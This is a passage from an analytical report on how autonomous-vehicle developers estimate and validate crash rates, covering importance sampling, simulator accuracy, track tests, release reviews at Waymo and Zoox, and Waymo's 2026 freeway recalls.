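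Autoware.Universe, the open-source Level 4 system, drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated version of Mcity, the university's test track, with traffic lights and roundabouts. Liu and colleagues estimate that it crashed once every 332 miles, about 1,000 times as often as human drivers. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the software, since the simulator counts contacts below 5 mph and crash records miss many minor collisions, but that could hardly explain a factor of 1,000. The software also received the true positions of all vehicles, so the estimate leaves out crashes that perception errors would cause.

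The test also revealed faults that nobody had written a scenario for:

- When another vehicle edged into a roundabout, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck, but only if the two vehicles were in a particular position relative to each other. Its developers fixed this after the researchers reported it.
- When it had right of way, it did not slow for an aggressive driver until that driver was already in its path.
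- On a green light it stopped in the middle of a junction for a car on the cross street, because its prediction software did not take into account that the other car had a red light.

The result is strong evidence about Autoware but a weak test of the method, because Autoware crashes often enough for ordinary simulation to measure its crash rate. Estimating a crash rate with a 20% standard error takes about 25 crashes with plain sampling. At one crash per 332 miles, ordinary simulation would produce those in 8,300 miles. A car as safe as a human driver would need more than 8 million miles, and estimating its rate of deaths would take far more. The highway experiments of 2021 and 2023 are better evidence that the approach works for systems that rarely crash. In all of these tests the surrounding traffic was all vehicles, so none of the estimates cover events such as a child running out from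 behind a van.

### From near misses to crashes

*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that includes practitioners' comments, reports that some developers already use a related method called subset simulation, which reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. The engineers might run 1,000 random passes of the van and keep the 100 in which the taxi came closest to the child. They would then generate 1,000 variations of those, keep the closest 100 again, and repeat until about a tenth of the runs in a round end in a crash. If that takes six rounds, or about 6,000 runs, the estimated crash probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

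The practitioners struggled most with the number of parameters in a realistic scenario. The method also relies on near misses to guide the search towards crashes. For example, a taxi that brakes well for every child it detects may have no near misses to guide the search, yet still hit a child it fails to detect.

### Zoox's combined estimate

Zoox outlined an industrial version in the article that CleanTechnica reprinted. Its software searches simulated scenarios for the conditions in which a collision is most likely, then generates finer variations of those conditions. Zoox weights the results by how often its fleet encounters such conditions. It also replays recorded drives with the latest software, using machine learning to select rare and dangerous moments.

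This gives a predicted rate for the driving software. Zoox adds the risk from hardware faults and from operations, including mistakes by remote staff and failures of their tools. The total must meet Zoox's target, derived from human crash data, before any safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operations goes ahead.

With invented numbers for the example taxi, the sum might look like this:

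| Source of risk | Injury crashes per million miles | Miles per injury crash |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | 0.45 | 2.2 million |
| Hardware | 0.05 | 20 million |
| Operations | 0.10 | 10 million |
| Total | 0.60 | 1.7 million |

The taxi meets its target of at least 1.5 million miles per injury crash. But if the true figure for the driving software is 20% higher, the total rises to 0.69 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 1.45 million miles, and the taxi misses the target. Engineers should therefore compare the target with a cautious upper limit on the crash rate instead of the best estimate. Zoox's article gives no margin of error.

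A single total lets Zoox compare risks that separate teams would otherwise judge by different standards. But it combines a well-measured hardware risk with a rough guess about remote staff. The search for likely collisions also covers only conditions that the simulated scenarios can include, and Zoox had to recall its whole fleet over heavy smoke three weeks before it published the framework.

Zoox has not published its predictions, but if it did, outsiders could check some of them. According to The Next Web, NHTSA had logged 123 collisions involving Zoox vehicles in autonomous mode by March 2026. That is enough to test a predicted collision rate but not a predicted death rate.

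### Waymo's "what if" simulations

Waymo has also estimated crash rates by adding simulated collisions to the real ones. It simulates what would have happened if the test driver had not taken over. Leaving out the simulated collisions would make the software look safer than it is, because a careful test driver prevents some crashes.

In 2020, Waymo researchers led by Matthew Schwall published results from 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, nearly all with a test driver on board. The cars had 18 actual contacts with other vehicles, people or objects, and the simulations added 29. That is one contact per 339,000 miles if only the actual contacts are counted, or one per 130,000 miles if all 47 are.

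These events come from ordinary driving and need no weights. But the engineers have to assume how other road users would have reacted, so an attentive driver who would have braked in reality may crash in the simulation, or a driver who would have crashed may brake in time. The method also cannot find events too rare to show up in the miles driven. Waymo therefore also runs large simulated deployments to measure the software's overall performance.

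### A few runs that decide the result

The weights in importance sampling can differ so much that most of the runs hardly matter. A standard check is the effective sample size,

nₑ = (Σw)² / Σw²

which is the number of equally weighted runs that would carry the same information. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, gives an example about the chance that a software project overruns badly. A plausible first attempt with 10,000 samples had an effective size of 4.9, and one sample carried 43% of the weight.

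In the taxi example, 22 of the 225 runs crashed, each with a weight of 1/100,000, so the estimate is just under one in a million. If one more of those runs had crashed, with a weight of 1/1,000, the estimate would rise to 5.4 in a million, and that single run would account for 82% of it. The formula would then give an effective size of 1.5 for the 23 crashes alone.

At least a reviewer can see this problem in the results. It is worse if the run with the large weight never comes up.

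### Failures the sampler never visits

Suppose half of the taxi's crashes involve children coming from behind the van and half involve children coming from the opposite kerb. The sampler has learned to produce the first kind and draws the second only once in 100,000 runs. In a study of 225 runs, there is a 99.8% chance that no child comes from the opposite kerb. The estimate is then about half the true rate, with even weights and a small standard error. In the remaining 0.2% of cases, such a crash occurs with a weight of 0.05, and the estimate is more than 200 times too high. The estimates would average to the true rate over many repetitions, but a developer who runs the study once will almost certainly get an answer that is too low.

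Arief, Bai and colleagues warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) that common methods can underestimate risk without the usual checks detecting it. More simulated crashes do not necessarily mean a better estimate. When Feng and colleagues (2023) trained simulated traffic on data from its own latest behaviour, the traffic caused more and more crashes, but the estimated crash rate was too low.

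One protection is to draw a fixed share of runs, perhaps a tenth or a half, from natural traffic. This limits the weights, but these runs rarely include a one-in-a-million crash. Engineers can also use the hazard list to identify known types of failure, build a separate sampler for each, and combine the samplers. Arief and colleagues estimate an upper limit on the crash probability. They train a classifier to enclose the whole dangerous region, so that mistakes make the limit too high instead of too low. The guarantee requires that moving further in a dangerous direction never makes a situation safe again, which may not be true for a neural network.

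### Behaviour missing from the traffic model

Weighting the results corrects for differences between how often engineers simulate an event and how often the traffic model predicts it, but not for errors in the model itself. If the model never includes a child running into the road, the estimated risk to such children will be zero, however many simulations the engineers run.

A model based on human traffic may also lack behaviour that driverless cars provoke, such as people stepping in front of a taxi because they expect it to stop. The simulated sensors and brakes may not behave like real ones. The developer also needs to allow separately for conditions nobody has modelled, for example by using the rate at which new conditions still appear in the logs.

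### What a reviewer should ask to see

A predicted crash rate is almost impossible for a reviewer to judge without the data behind the natural frequencies and the exact rule for altering them. Published descriptions of that rule can be unclear. The formula Liu and colleagues print for the altered traffic gives probabilities that add up to 3,000 instead of one, so another team could not reproduce the test from the paper alone.

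| Request | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| The weights of all simulated crashes | A few crashes make up most of the estimate |
| Crashes sorted by cause and severity | A serious hazard from the hazard list never appears |
| Repeated studies with a different sampler and stand-in model | The estimates differ by more than their stated errors |
| A comparison with plain sampling on a common event, such as hard braking | The weighted rate does not match the plain one |
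| The result under different assumptions about pedestrians | The taxi passes only with the most favourable ones |

The reviewer can also ask for a test with a planted fault. An engineer outside the team changes the software so that, for instance, the taxi ignores children coming from the left in the rain, and calculates how much this should raise the crash rate. The team then searches for failures and estimates the crash rate as usual, without knowing what has changed. If the estimated rate barely rises, the method would probably have missed a real fault of the same kind.

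## Whether simulation results can be trusted

Most scenario scores and predicted crash rates come from simulators. A simulator can model braking accurately and still show a camera detecting a half-hidden child much earlier than it would on the road. Engineers therefore have to establish, for each use of a simulator, how large its errors are and whether they could change a conclusion about safety.

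### What each kind of simulator can test

| Kind | Good for testing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded drives | Perception, on real sensor data | Other road users do not respond to the tested car |
| Replay with road users who react | Merging, yielding and following | The reactions may be unrealistic |
| Synthetic sensor data | Scenes too dangerous or awkward to record | Perception may find the simulated data easier or harder than real data |
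| Learned world models | Rare scenes in many variations | Objects may change or vanish, and nobody knows how likely each scene is |

Developers combine these methods. In 2022, according to Kusano and colleagues, Waymo's engineers mostly staged conflicts on a test track, recorded them with the car's real sensors and ran new software on the recordings. They could then change the other road users' positions or speeds in the simulation, so the test drivers could keep a safe distance while the simulated version came close to a crash. For high-speed conflicts and for layouts the track lacked, such as light rail crossings, they simulated all the sensor data.

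### Why plain replay breaks down

Suppose an engineer replays a drive in which the taxi passed the parked van at 30 mph with another car 15 metres behind. The new software slows the taxi to 20 mph, braking at a comfortable 2 m/s². The car behind keeps its recorded speed and hits the taxi about 4.5 seconds after the braking starts. A real driver would have slowed down, so this crash would not have happened on the road.

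False passes are harder to spot. Suppose a driver in the recording braked because the taxi signalled to merge. If the new software fails to signal, the recorded driver still brakes in the simulation, and the merge looks safe.

The recorded sensor data also stop matching the taxi's position. After one second of braking at 8 m/s², the taxi is 4 metres behind the point where the camera took the recorded picture, so a program has to reconstruct the view from the new position. Plain replay is therefore sound for testing perception along the recorded path and for testing the first moments of a new decision. Engineers should discard the results from the point when another road user would have reacted.

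When Waymo counts collisions in its scenario tests, it leaves out impacts to the rear of its car and impacts while the car is stationary. This removes many false crashes, but it would also hide real ones caused by needless braking. Kusano and colleagues explain that estimating such follow-on collisions would require a probabilistic model of other people's behaviour, which was outside the scope of the test.

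### Road users who react

The usual remedy is to replace the recorded road users with models that respond to the taxi. Some follow a simple rule, such as keeping a two-second gap, and others are trained on recorded traffic. The test results then depend on how these models behave. For example, the taxi's needless hard braking looks harmless if the simulated driver behind it always brakes in time, and the taxi may never merge if simulated drivers never yield.

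In Liu and colleagues' simulation, Michigan drivers crashed at a rate within about 2% of the real one, probably in part because of the tuning. But the researchers had no real measurements of traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights to compare with the simulated ones. The match also covers only crashes among human drivers, so it is weak evidence about how people react to a driverless taxi that stops unexpectedly.

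A public contest that Waymo launched in 2023 tests simulations of ordinary behaviour more directly. Each entry receives about one second of a recorded scene and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The score depends on how well the real speeds, distances and collisions fit the spread of those versions. This is a fair test of everyday traffic, but very few eight-second recordings contain an emergency such as a child running into the road.

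### Synthetic sensor data

Synthetic sensor data have to reproduce whatever the perception software responds to, which may differ from what a person would notice. London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* describes how the simulation company rFpro checked its lighting, fog and cloud against theory, and its camera model against both theory and experiments. These checks are useful, but correct fog physics does not establish that a detector finds a child at the same distance in simulated fog as in real fog. Engineers need to compare the detector's results on real and simulated versions of the same scene to establish that.

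In 2023, Sebastian Huch and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich built a lidar dataset that paired real recordings with simulated copies of the same scenarios. They trained object detectors on each set and tested them all on real data. The detectors trained on simulated data scored about 14% lower in average precision than those trained on real data. Adding a simple noise model to the simulator reduced the difference.

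The 14% loss from matched scenes measures the gap in training. A more direct check for safety testing would run one fixed detector on both real and simulated data, then compare how well it performs and how much later it detects a child in one than the other. Still, the loss is a good reason not to assume that simulated echoes are close enough to real ones. Kusano and colleagues report that the car's performance in their tests depends heavily on how realistic the sensor data is, and they want validated sensor simulation wherever a developer relies mainly on synthetic scenes.

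### Learned world models

A world model is a neural network that learns from recorded drives to generate the next moment of a scene, given the previous moments and what the car does. Nvidia announced its Cosmos models in January 2025, and the British developer Wayve announced GAIA-2 that March. GAIA-2 generates matching video for several cameras and lets engineers set the weather, the traffic and the car's movements. Waymo's model, announced in February 2026 and built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, generates lidar data as well as camera images.

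With such a model, engineers could generate a thousand versions of the Las Vegas fire scene, which nobody could stage. It would be harder to determine what happened in them than in a conventional simulator, which stores the child's position and height. In a fully generated scene, the child may exist only in the images, so engineers have to estimate positions from those images before they can tell whether the taxi hit anyone. The child may also become taller while crossing the road, or go behind the van and not reappear.

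Recorded drives contain very few collisions, so a model trained on them might generate children who always stop in time. If the driving software learned from the same drives, conditions such as heavy smoke may be missing from both its training and the simulated tests. Importance sampling also requires an estimate of how often each scene occurs in real traffic, which a generated scene does not come with. Liu and colleagues consider world models promising but think closing the gap to reality will take more research. For now the models seem better suited to finding failures, which engineers can then reproduce by other means, than to estimating a crash rate.

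### Measuring the error

To check a simulator, engineers first write down what it is for. In the van example, the purpose might be to predict whether the taxi, driving at up to 30 mph in daylight on a dry road, hits a child who steps out from behind a parked van, and the speed of any impact. Wet roads and low sun are then outside the simulator's limits until someone tests it for those conditions.

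Next they run the scenario on a track with a dummy child, copy the measured positions into the simulator and run the same software there. They compare how long the software takes to detect the dummy once it is visible, the time until the brakes take hold, the deceleration, the distance left and any impact speed. Comparing only the outcome is risky, because errors can cancel. If the child appears 12 metres ahead, a simulated taxi that starts braking 0.2 seconds too early but brakes at only 5.3 m/s² hits the child at 22 mph, the same speed as a real taxi that brakes at 8 m/s². Correcting only the simulated brakes would then make the simulator underestimate the impact speed.

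Suppose the brakes are right, but the software detects the child 0.2 seconds too early in the simulator. The brakes then take hold after 0.3 seconds instead of the real 0.5. At 30 mph, with braking at 8 m/s², the results are:

| Child appears at | In the simulator | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | The taxi hits the child at 16 mph | The taxi hits the child at 22 mph |
| 16 m | The taxi stops 0.7 m short | The taxi hits the child at 12 mph |
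| 20 m | The taxi stops 4.7 m short | The taxi stops 2.1 m short |

The taxi covers 2.7 metres in 0.2 seconds, so if the child appears between 15.3 and 17.9 metres ahead, the simulated taxi passes a test that the real one fails.

Computing time could easily cause an error of this kind. Waymo's simulator does not run in real time, so without a correction, each software module would probably finish before the next sensor data arrived. The company's engineers therefore delay every module by its 95th-percentile running time on real cars, which should be a conservative estimate.

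### Carrying the error into the crash rate

If the child is equally likely to appear anywhere from 5 to 50 metres ahead, the simulated taxi hits the child in 23% of cases and the real one in 29%, a collision rate 26% higher. In the example taxi's combined estimate, the driving software contributed 0.45 injury crashes per million miles. If the same error affected all of those crashes, that figure would rise to 0.57 and the total to 0.72. The taxi would then have one injury crash per 1.4 million miles, missing its target of one per 1.5 million.

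Engineers could correct for this by adding 0.2 seconds to every simulated run, but that would ignore the spread of the error. With a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, the simulated detection comes more than 0.4 seconds too early in about one run in 40, and in those runs the real taxi needs over 20 metres to stop. A better method is to draw the extra delay at random from the errors measured on the track, repeat the whole estimate many times and compare the unfavourable end of the results with the target. The engineers should measure the error on track runs that they did not use to tune the simulator.

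### What track comparisons have found

Before each launch of driverless service, Waymo repeats about 70 of its scenarios on a track, using soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists and the same software as in the simulator. A specialist sits behind the wheel but lets the car continue even if it is about to hit the dummy. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track tests and if, in most runs, the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one, meaning it has slowed no more.

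Kusano and colleagues conclude that the simulator gives a conservative estimate of collisions, but they don't report how large the differences were. Their criteria are also loose enough that a simulator could meet them while being too optimistic in nearly half the runs. A simulator that is badly wrong in one scenario out of 100 has a 49% chance of showing no such error in 70 runs. And a simulated car that brakes too weakly is more likely to hit a pedestrian but less likely to be hit from behind, so the same error can make the simulator conservative about one type of collision and optimistic about the other.

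Waymo also ran its full evaluation about ten times with the same software. In 95% of comparisons, a scenario group's collision score changed by no more than 1.5% of its scenarios, and its serious injury score by no more than 0.6%. The simulator is therefore very repeatable, but it could still produce the same error in every run.

In an independent comparison from 2020, Daniel Fremont and colleagues used simulation to select tests in which a pedestrian crossed in front of a car running Baidu's Apollo software, then repeated them with a dummy on a track in California. Of the tests that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. So about one in 15 simulated passes failed on the track. The study was small and its simulator is now old, but simulated passes that are wrong this often could not show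 that a car meets a requirement of at most one late detection in 15,000 encounters.

### What a closed course adds and leaves out

Tests on a closed course use the car's real sensors, computers, brakes and tyres, with any faults that nobody thought to model. In Michigan's tests of a Tesla, the dummies rode on robotic platforms low enough for a car to drive over. The platforms adjusted their movements to the car's measured position and speed, so the conflict began at the planned distance. The car received no data from the test equipment and had to rely on its own sensors.

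Busy traffic would need too many robots, so Liu and colleagues also put a real Lincoln running Autoware on the empty track and surrounded it with virtual vehicles. In one run, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but still hit it, harming no one. They report that the crashes were consistent with those in pure simulation. This is useful evidence about the vehicle's physical response, but not about perception or traffic, because the software again received the vehicles' true positions and the traffic consisted of the same kind of virtual vehicles. The track can also add the virtual vehicles to the camera images, which would test perception too.

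Track tests reproduce only part of what happens on real roads. Soft vehicle targets have limited top speeds and can't move sideways as fast as some scenarios require. A dummy child follows a programmed path and doesn't hesitate or look up at an approaching vehicle. A track has only a few junction layouts and little of the clutter of a shopping street. Track tests also don't show how often children run into the road, so engineers can use them to correct the simulated outcome of an encounter but not the frequency of encounters.

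### What the UN rules ask of simulation tools

The rules that the UN's vehicle forum adopted in June 2026 make much of this mandatory. According to London, the draft required manufacturers to state each toolchain's scope, limits, assumptions and sources of uncertainty, document estimates of numerical error, and explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a late proposal to amend the draft by giving scope and limitations their own paragraph.

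The draft set no minimum level of realism and required only that quality be proportionate to the risk. London suggests using the most accurate simulation achievable for high-stakes decisions, and rFpro sells such simulation. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that, more generally, the draft took a "safety assurance" approach instead of using explicit performance metrics. Even if a manufacturer documented the 0.2-second error honestly, the assessor would therefore still have to judge whether it was too large.

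Guidance on simulation credibility is unfinished. It is part of a document on how to apply the rules, which the forum will not vote on before March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). At a May 2026 workshop on extending virtual testing to other vehicle rules, experts still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing*. One of the two new regulations is also not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of it on 30 July, and it takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

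The European Commission has proposed guidance that would let assessors run their own confirmatory tests virtually, within the scope and capability of the toolchain. If assessors use the manufacturer's simulator, the simulated car will detect the child 0.2 seconds too early in their tests too, and they will confirm the wrong result. They can avoid this by choosing a few scenarios the manufacturer has not seen, asking for the simulator's predictions, and then running the scenarios on a track.

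## Road testing and the decision to release

Simulators and test tracks leave out much of what happens on a street, so developers also test on public roads and remove human supervision in stages. Before each stage, someone has to decide whether the evidence justifies the extra risk.

### From a test driver to paying passengers

Waymo starts in a new area with people driving its cars. The system then drives with a trained test driver who can take over, and the company removes that driver only after a formal review. Developers can also run new software alongside the old version without letting it control the car, and they often carry their own staff in driverless cars before the public.

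| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test driver on board | How the whole car behaves in real traffic | What would have happened if the driver had not taken over |
| New software running silently beside the old | Where the two versions disagree, at no added risk | How traffic would respond to the new version |
| No driver, staff as passengers | Whether the car copes with faults, road closures and police when nobody can take over | How ordinary passengers behave |
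| No driver, public as passengers | How often common events happen, at all hours | For a long time, how often the most serious crashes happen |

In a silent run, often called shadow mode, the new software receives live sensor data but can't control the car. This works well for comparing what the current and new versions detect, but less well for comparing their decisions because, as in plain replay, neither the sensor data nor other road users respond to what the new version would have done.

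Employees riding in a test car know not to open a door into traffic, and they report when the car behaves oddly. But pedestrians nearby have not agreed to take part in a test, and they face the same risk whoever is in the car.

In early 2020 Waymo gave 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week in Arizona, of which 5 to 10% were driverless. By that September, 74,000 of its 20 million self-driving miles had been driverless. Even if there had been no collisions in those 74,000 miles, the zero-failure calculation would rule out only collision rates above one per 25,000 miles. Waymo therefore had to rely almost entirely on other evidence to justify removing the driver.

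### Why intervention counts mislead

For years, journalists ranked self-driving companies by how far their test cars drove between human interventions, using figures that California required the companies to report. The ranking is a poor guide to safety because drivers intervene for many reasons, and only some interventions prevent a crash. Suppose car A needs an intervention every 1,000 miles, mostly for awkward parking, and only one in 1,000 of them prevents a crash. Car B needs one every 20,000 miles, but half of them prevent a crash. Without a human driver, A would crash once every million miles and B once every 40,000. B would rank 20 times better than A even though it would crash 25 times as often.

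The number of interventions also depends on the roads a company chooses and on what it tells its test drivers. A driver told to take over at the first doubt will intervene more often than one told to wait. If managers treat the count as a score, they give drivers a reason to wait too long. Some errors never lead to an intervention. For example, a self-driving taxi might pass a parked van at 30 mph, too fast to stop if a child stepped out from behind it. If no child is there, the test driver has nothing to react to and the error isn't counted.

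Simulating what would have happened without each takeover is more informative, and Waymo does this to predict collisions. Waymo considers this evidence very credible because the software being tested was driving nearly the whole time.

### The risk of the test itself

A test driver protects other people only by paying attention, which gets harder as the software improves. As an invented example, suppose an early version makes a dangerous error every 5,000 miles and an alert driver catches 99.9% of them, leaving one uncaught error every 5 million miles. A later version makes a dangerous error only every 100,000 miles, but the driver, bored by weeks of uneventful driving, catches 95% of them. That leaves one uncaught error every 2 million miles, so the test car is now more dangerous even though its software is better. The Uber crash in Tempe, where the operator had been looking at her phone,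 shows how badly this protection can fail.

Developers can shorten shifts, monitor where drivers look and put a second person in the car. Waymo has a programme for managing driver fatigue. Developers can also use only simulation and the track to test situations in which a driver would have no time to react, such as a child stepping out 12 metres ahead.

### Carrying evidence over to new software

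A new version of the driving software is usually ready by the time the old one has driven enough miles to be well understood. Restarting the mileage count at zero wastes evidence, but carrying over all the old miles assumes that the update did no harm. Conservative Bayesian inference is a compromise in which engineers state the few things they are prepared to believe about the crash rate, then calculate with the least favourable set of beliefs that fits those statements. Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues, who study software reliability, have applied this approach to software that replaces an older version.

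The example taxi is allowed at most one injury crash per 1.5 million miles. The old version has driven 18 million miles without one, so the engineers are 95% sure that its rate is at most one per 6 million. They are also 95% sure that the update has not raised the rate. The two 5% chances of being wrong add up to 10%, so they can be at least 90% sure that the new version's rate is at most one per 6 million.

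Call this confidence θ, the rate of one per 6 million ε, and the permitted rate p. After n miles without an injury crash, the engineers can be at least this confident that the new version meets the limit:

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

The formula is pessimistic in two ways. It assumes that if the new version is good, it is only as good as ε, and that if it is bad, its rate is only just above p, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. With θ at 90%, the engineers reach 95% confidence after 1.5 million miles. The saving shrinks quickly as their trust in the update falls:

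| Confidence that the update did not raise the rate | Crash-free miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.5 million |
| 85% | 3.1 million |
| 75% | 4.2 million |
| Old version's record ignored | 4.5 million |

If the new version has an injury crash, the engineers also have to state the lowest crash rate they consider possible. Otherwise, the least favourable belief would be that a good version never crashes, and a single crash would reduce confidence that the version is good to zero.

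The argument depends on the 95% figure for the update, which road testing can't establish in time. Engineers have to estimate it by rerunning earlier tests, comparing the two versions in simulation and analysing what the change could affect. That estimate can be wrong. In August 2025, a change to Waymo's prediction software led its cars to drive past stopped school buses. Waymo reported no collisions from this, so an update can leave the crash rate unchanged and still make one dangerous behaviour much more common. Engineers therefore need to check whether the update is worse on each important behaviour, as well as overall. The miles driven with the earlier version must also come from similar roads, because a clean record on city streets is weak evidence of safety on a freeway.

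### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo reviews a release before any safety-relevant software update, expansion into a new area or change of vehicle, according to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*. It uses the twelve acceptance criteria that Favarò and colleagues published in 2025. They fall roughly into four groups:

| Group | Criteria | Numbers or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted driving | Collision avoidance, collision rate, impeded progress, traffic rules | Mostly numbers: scores and rates compared with targets |
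| Severe harm | High-severity situations; interactions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | Mostly judgement, informed by rates and coverage figures |
| Engineering work | System safety, cybersecurity, verification of requirements | Ratings of likelihood and severity, and the share of work completed |
| Known and new problems | Severity of software bugs, risk management, monitoring in the field | Ratings, deadlines and judgement |

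"Impeded progress" covers cars that stop, slow down or get stranded where they should not, especially near fast traffic. For high-severity situations, reviewers consider how the system performs in known dangerous scenarios and how often they still discover new ones. Engineers rate each bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, even if it caused no harm when they found it. Any single risk that remains above "very low" after mitigation is escalated with a deadline, and managers must review and approve how it is handled.

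The reviewers may reject a version that meets every target or approve one that misses a target. No criterion formally outranks the others, although Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked or restricted deployments. The reviewers also use road data from earlier versions if they consider it still relevant, so here too they have to consider what an update has changed.

### Who approves a release

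Each method has an owner, who proposes its targets and reports on the candidate release. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff weighs these reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, which in 2020 consisted of executives from safety, engineering and product, decides whether to approve the release. A separate team documents and challenges the process.

Waymo fixes its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to relax them for a release that is running late. But its Safety Board approves both the targets and the release, and everyone involved in these decisions works for the company. It makes sense to include product executives, who know what the service requires, but they also have an interest in launching it.

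Regulators also have some control over release. California has separate rules for paid service with and without a safety driver, and a company needs approval from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before it expands the area it serves, according to a letter about Waymo's service from the state commission that regulates paid rides (CPUC, 2026).

### Whether to add the risks together

Favarò and colleagues argue that nobody can yet combine risks from such different sources into one reliable figure. A collision rate, a list of open bugs and the chance of a cyberattack have no common unit, and the same weakness may appear under several criteria, so a simple sum could count it twice. Waymo therefore judges all the results together.

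Zoox adds its risks together, and the total has to meet the target before a change goes ahead. This stops the company from quietly excusing a poor result in one area by pointing to good ones elsewhere. It also makes trade-offs explicit. If mistakes by remote staff cause twice as many injuries as hardware faults, managers know where to spend money.

When the figures are added into a total, an error in one of them can decide whether the system passes, as the earlier taxi example showed. A committee that refuses to add them faces the same uncertainty, but outsiders have a harder time spotting it.

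The two approaches can work together. A company could calculate the total with a range for each part, refuse release if the cautious end of the total's range misses the target, and still require a separate judgement on risks it can't put into numbers.

### Release as a way of limiting exposure

Approval also covers how the software is released. According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo's board can exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog, cap the fleet's mileage, introduce the software to a few cars at a time, and set how many miles the fleet drives in each city.

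Suppose the predicted rate of serious crashes is 0.01 per million miles and the fleet drives 4 million miles a week. The expected number is 0.04 a week, or one about every 25 weeks. Chance plays a large part, and there is a 37% probability of no serious crash in any given 25 weeks. A cap matters most if the prediction is wrong:

| Miles per week | Average time between serious crashes if the prediction is right | If the true rate is ten times higher |
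|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 25 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| 400,000 | 250 weeks | 25 weeks |

The lower cap gives the company more time to discover its mistake before someone is badly hurt. But the cap also makes serious crashes less frequent, so the company has to look for the mistake in more common events, such as hard braking. If a new release drives 200,000 miles in its first week and the old one braked hard once every 1,000 miles, the company would expect about 200 hard stops at the old rate. A count of 260 would be a clear sign that something has changed, though not necessarily for the worse.

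The choice of city also affects the crash rate. Suppose the taxi has 0.01 serious crashes per million miles in dry weather and 0.05 in heavy rain. In a city with heavy rain on 2% of its miles, the average is 0.0108. In one with heavy rain on 15%, it is 0.016, which is nearly 50% higher. Starting in the dry city reduces harm while engineers improve the software, but they learn little about how the taxi drives in rain.

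These limits don't make each mile any safer. A child behind a parked van is in as much danger from a taxi in a fleet of ten as from one in a fleet of 4,000. A cap is a sensible precaution in case the predicted risk is wrong, but it can't justify releasing a system whose predicted risk is too high.

Waymo opened freeways to passengers in this gradual way. On 12 November 2025 it began offering driverless freeway rides in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, starting with riders who had signed up for new features (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US*, 2025). A year later, freeways were part of the service in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). By then Waymo had stopped freeway rides twice in 2026.

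### Waymo's cars on closed freeways

The first problems were in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it tracked and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. The Safety Board took up the matter on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on a recall a week later.

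This chronology comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 cars. Waymo said the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second cause resembles the school bus defect, in which the software also ranked two sensible rules in the wrong order.

In its original filing of 17 June, also published by NHTSA, Waymo promised software improvements without specifying them, but the amended version of 2 July describes them. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also improved its information on planned closures and let remote staff help more. It began updating cars on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June.

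Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in eight more incidents. On 6 November the company issued an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly used the shoulder, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

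On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order applied to the company's permits for public service and for driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Within a week, Waymo had stopped freeway rides across the country.

Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, with no final fix ready. It said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo filed another recall the same day, following a collision, that concerned officers directing traffic by hand.

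### What changed between the two recalls

| | June recall | November recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 3,871, fifth-generation system | 4,488, fifth and sixth generations |
| Events | 13, on three days in April and May | 11, from 1 October to 9 November |
| Defect | Entering construction zones and driving there at speed | Failing to recognise and avoid closed lanes |
| Remedy | New software and operating procedures | Cars kept off freeways while Waymo works on a fix |

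The description of the defect became broader. Lanes are closed for many reasons, and a repair designed around construction zones may not cover them all. But that gap can't fully explain why the problem continued, because the DMV complained that cars kept driving into active construction zones, which the June software was meant to prevent.

The fleet had also changed. The June recall covered every car that could then drive on freeways without a driver, all of which had the fifth-generation system. The sixth generation has different sensors, so results from the older cars may not carry over. According to Wilkins, however, both generations were involved in the October and November events, so new hardware alone can't explain them. A later software release might also have weakened the June repair. Waymo could test this by running the June software on recordings of the October events. If that version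 also enters the closed lanes, the repair was incomplete from the start; otherwise, a later change probably caused the failure.

### Checking a fix

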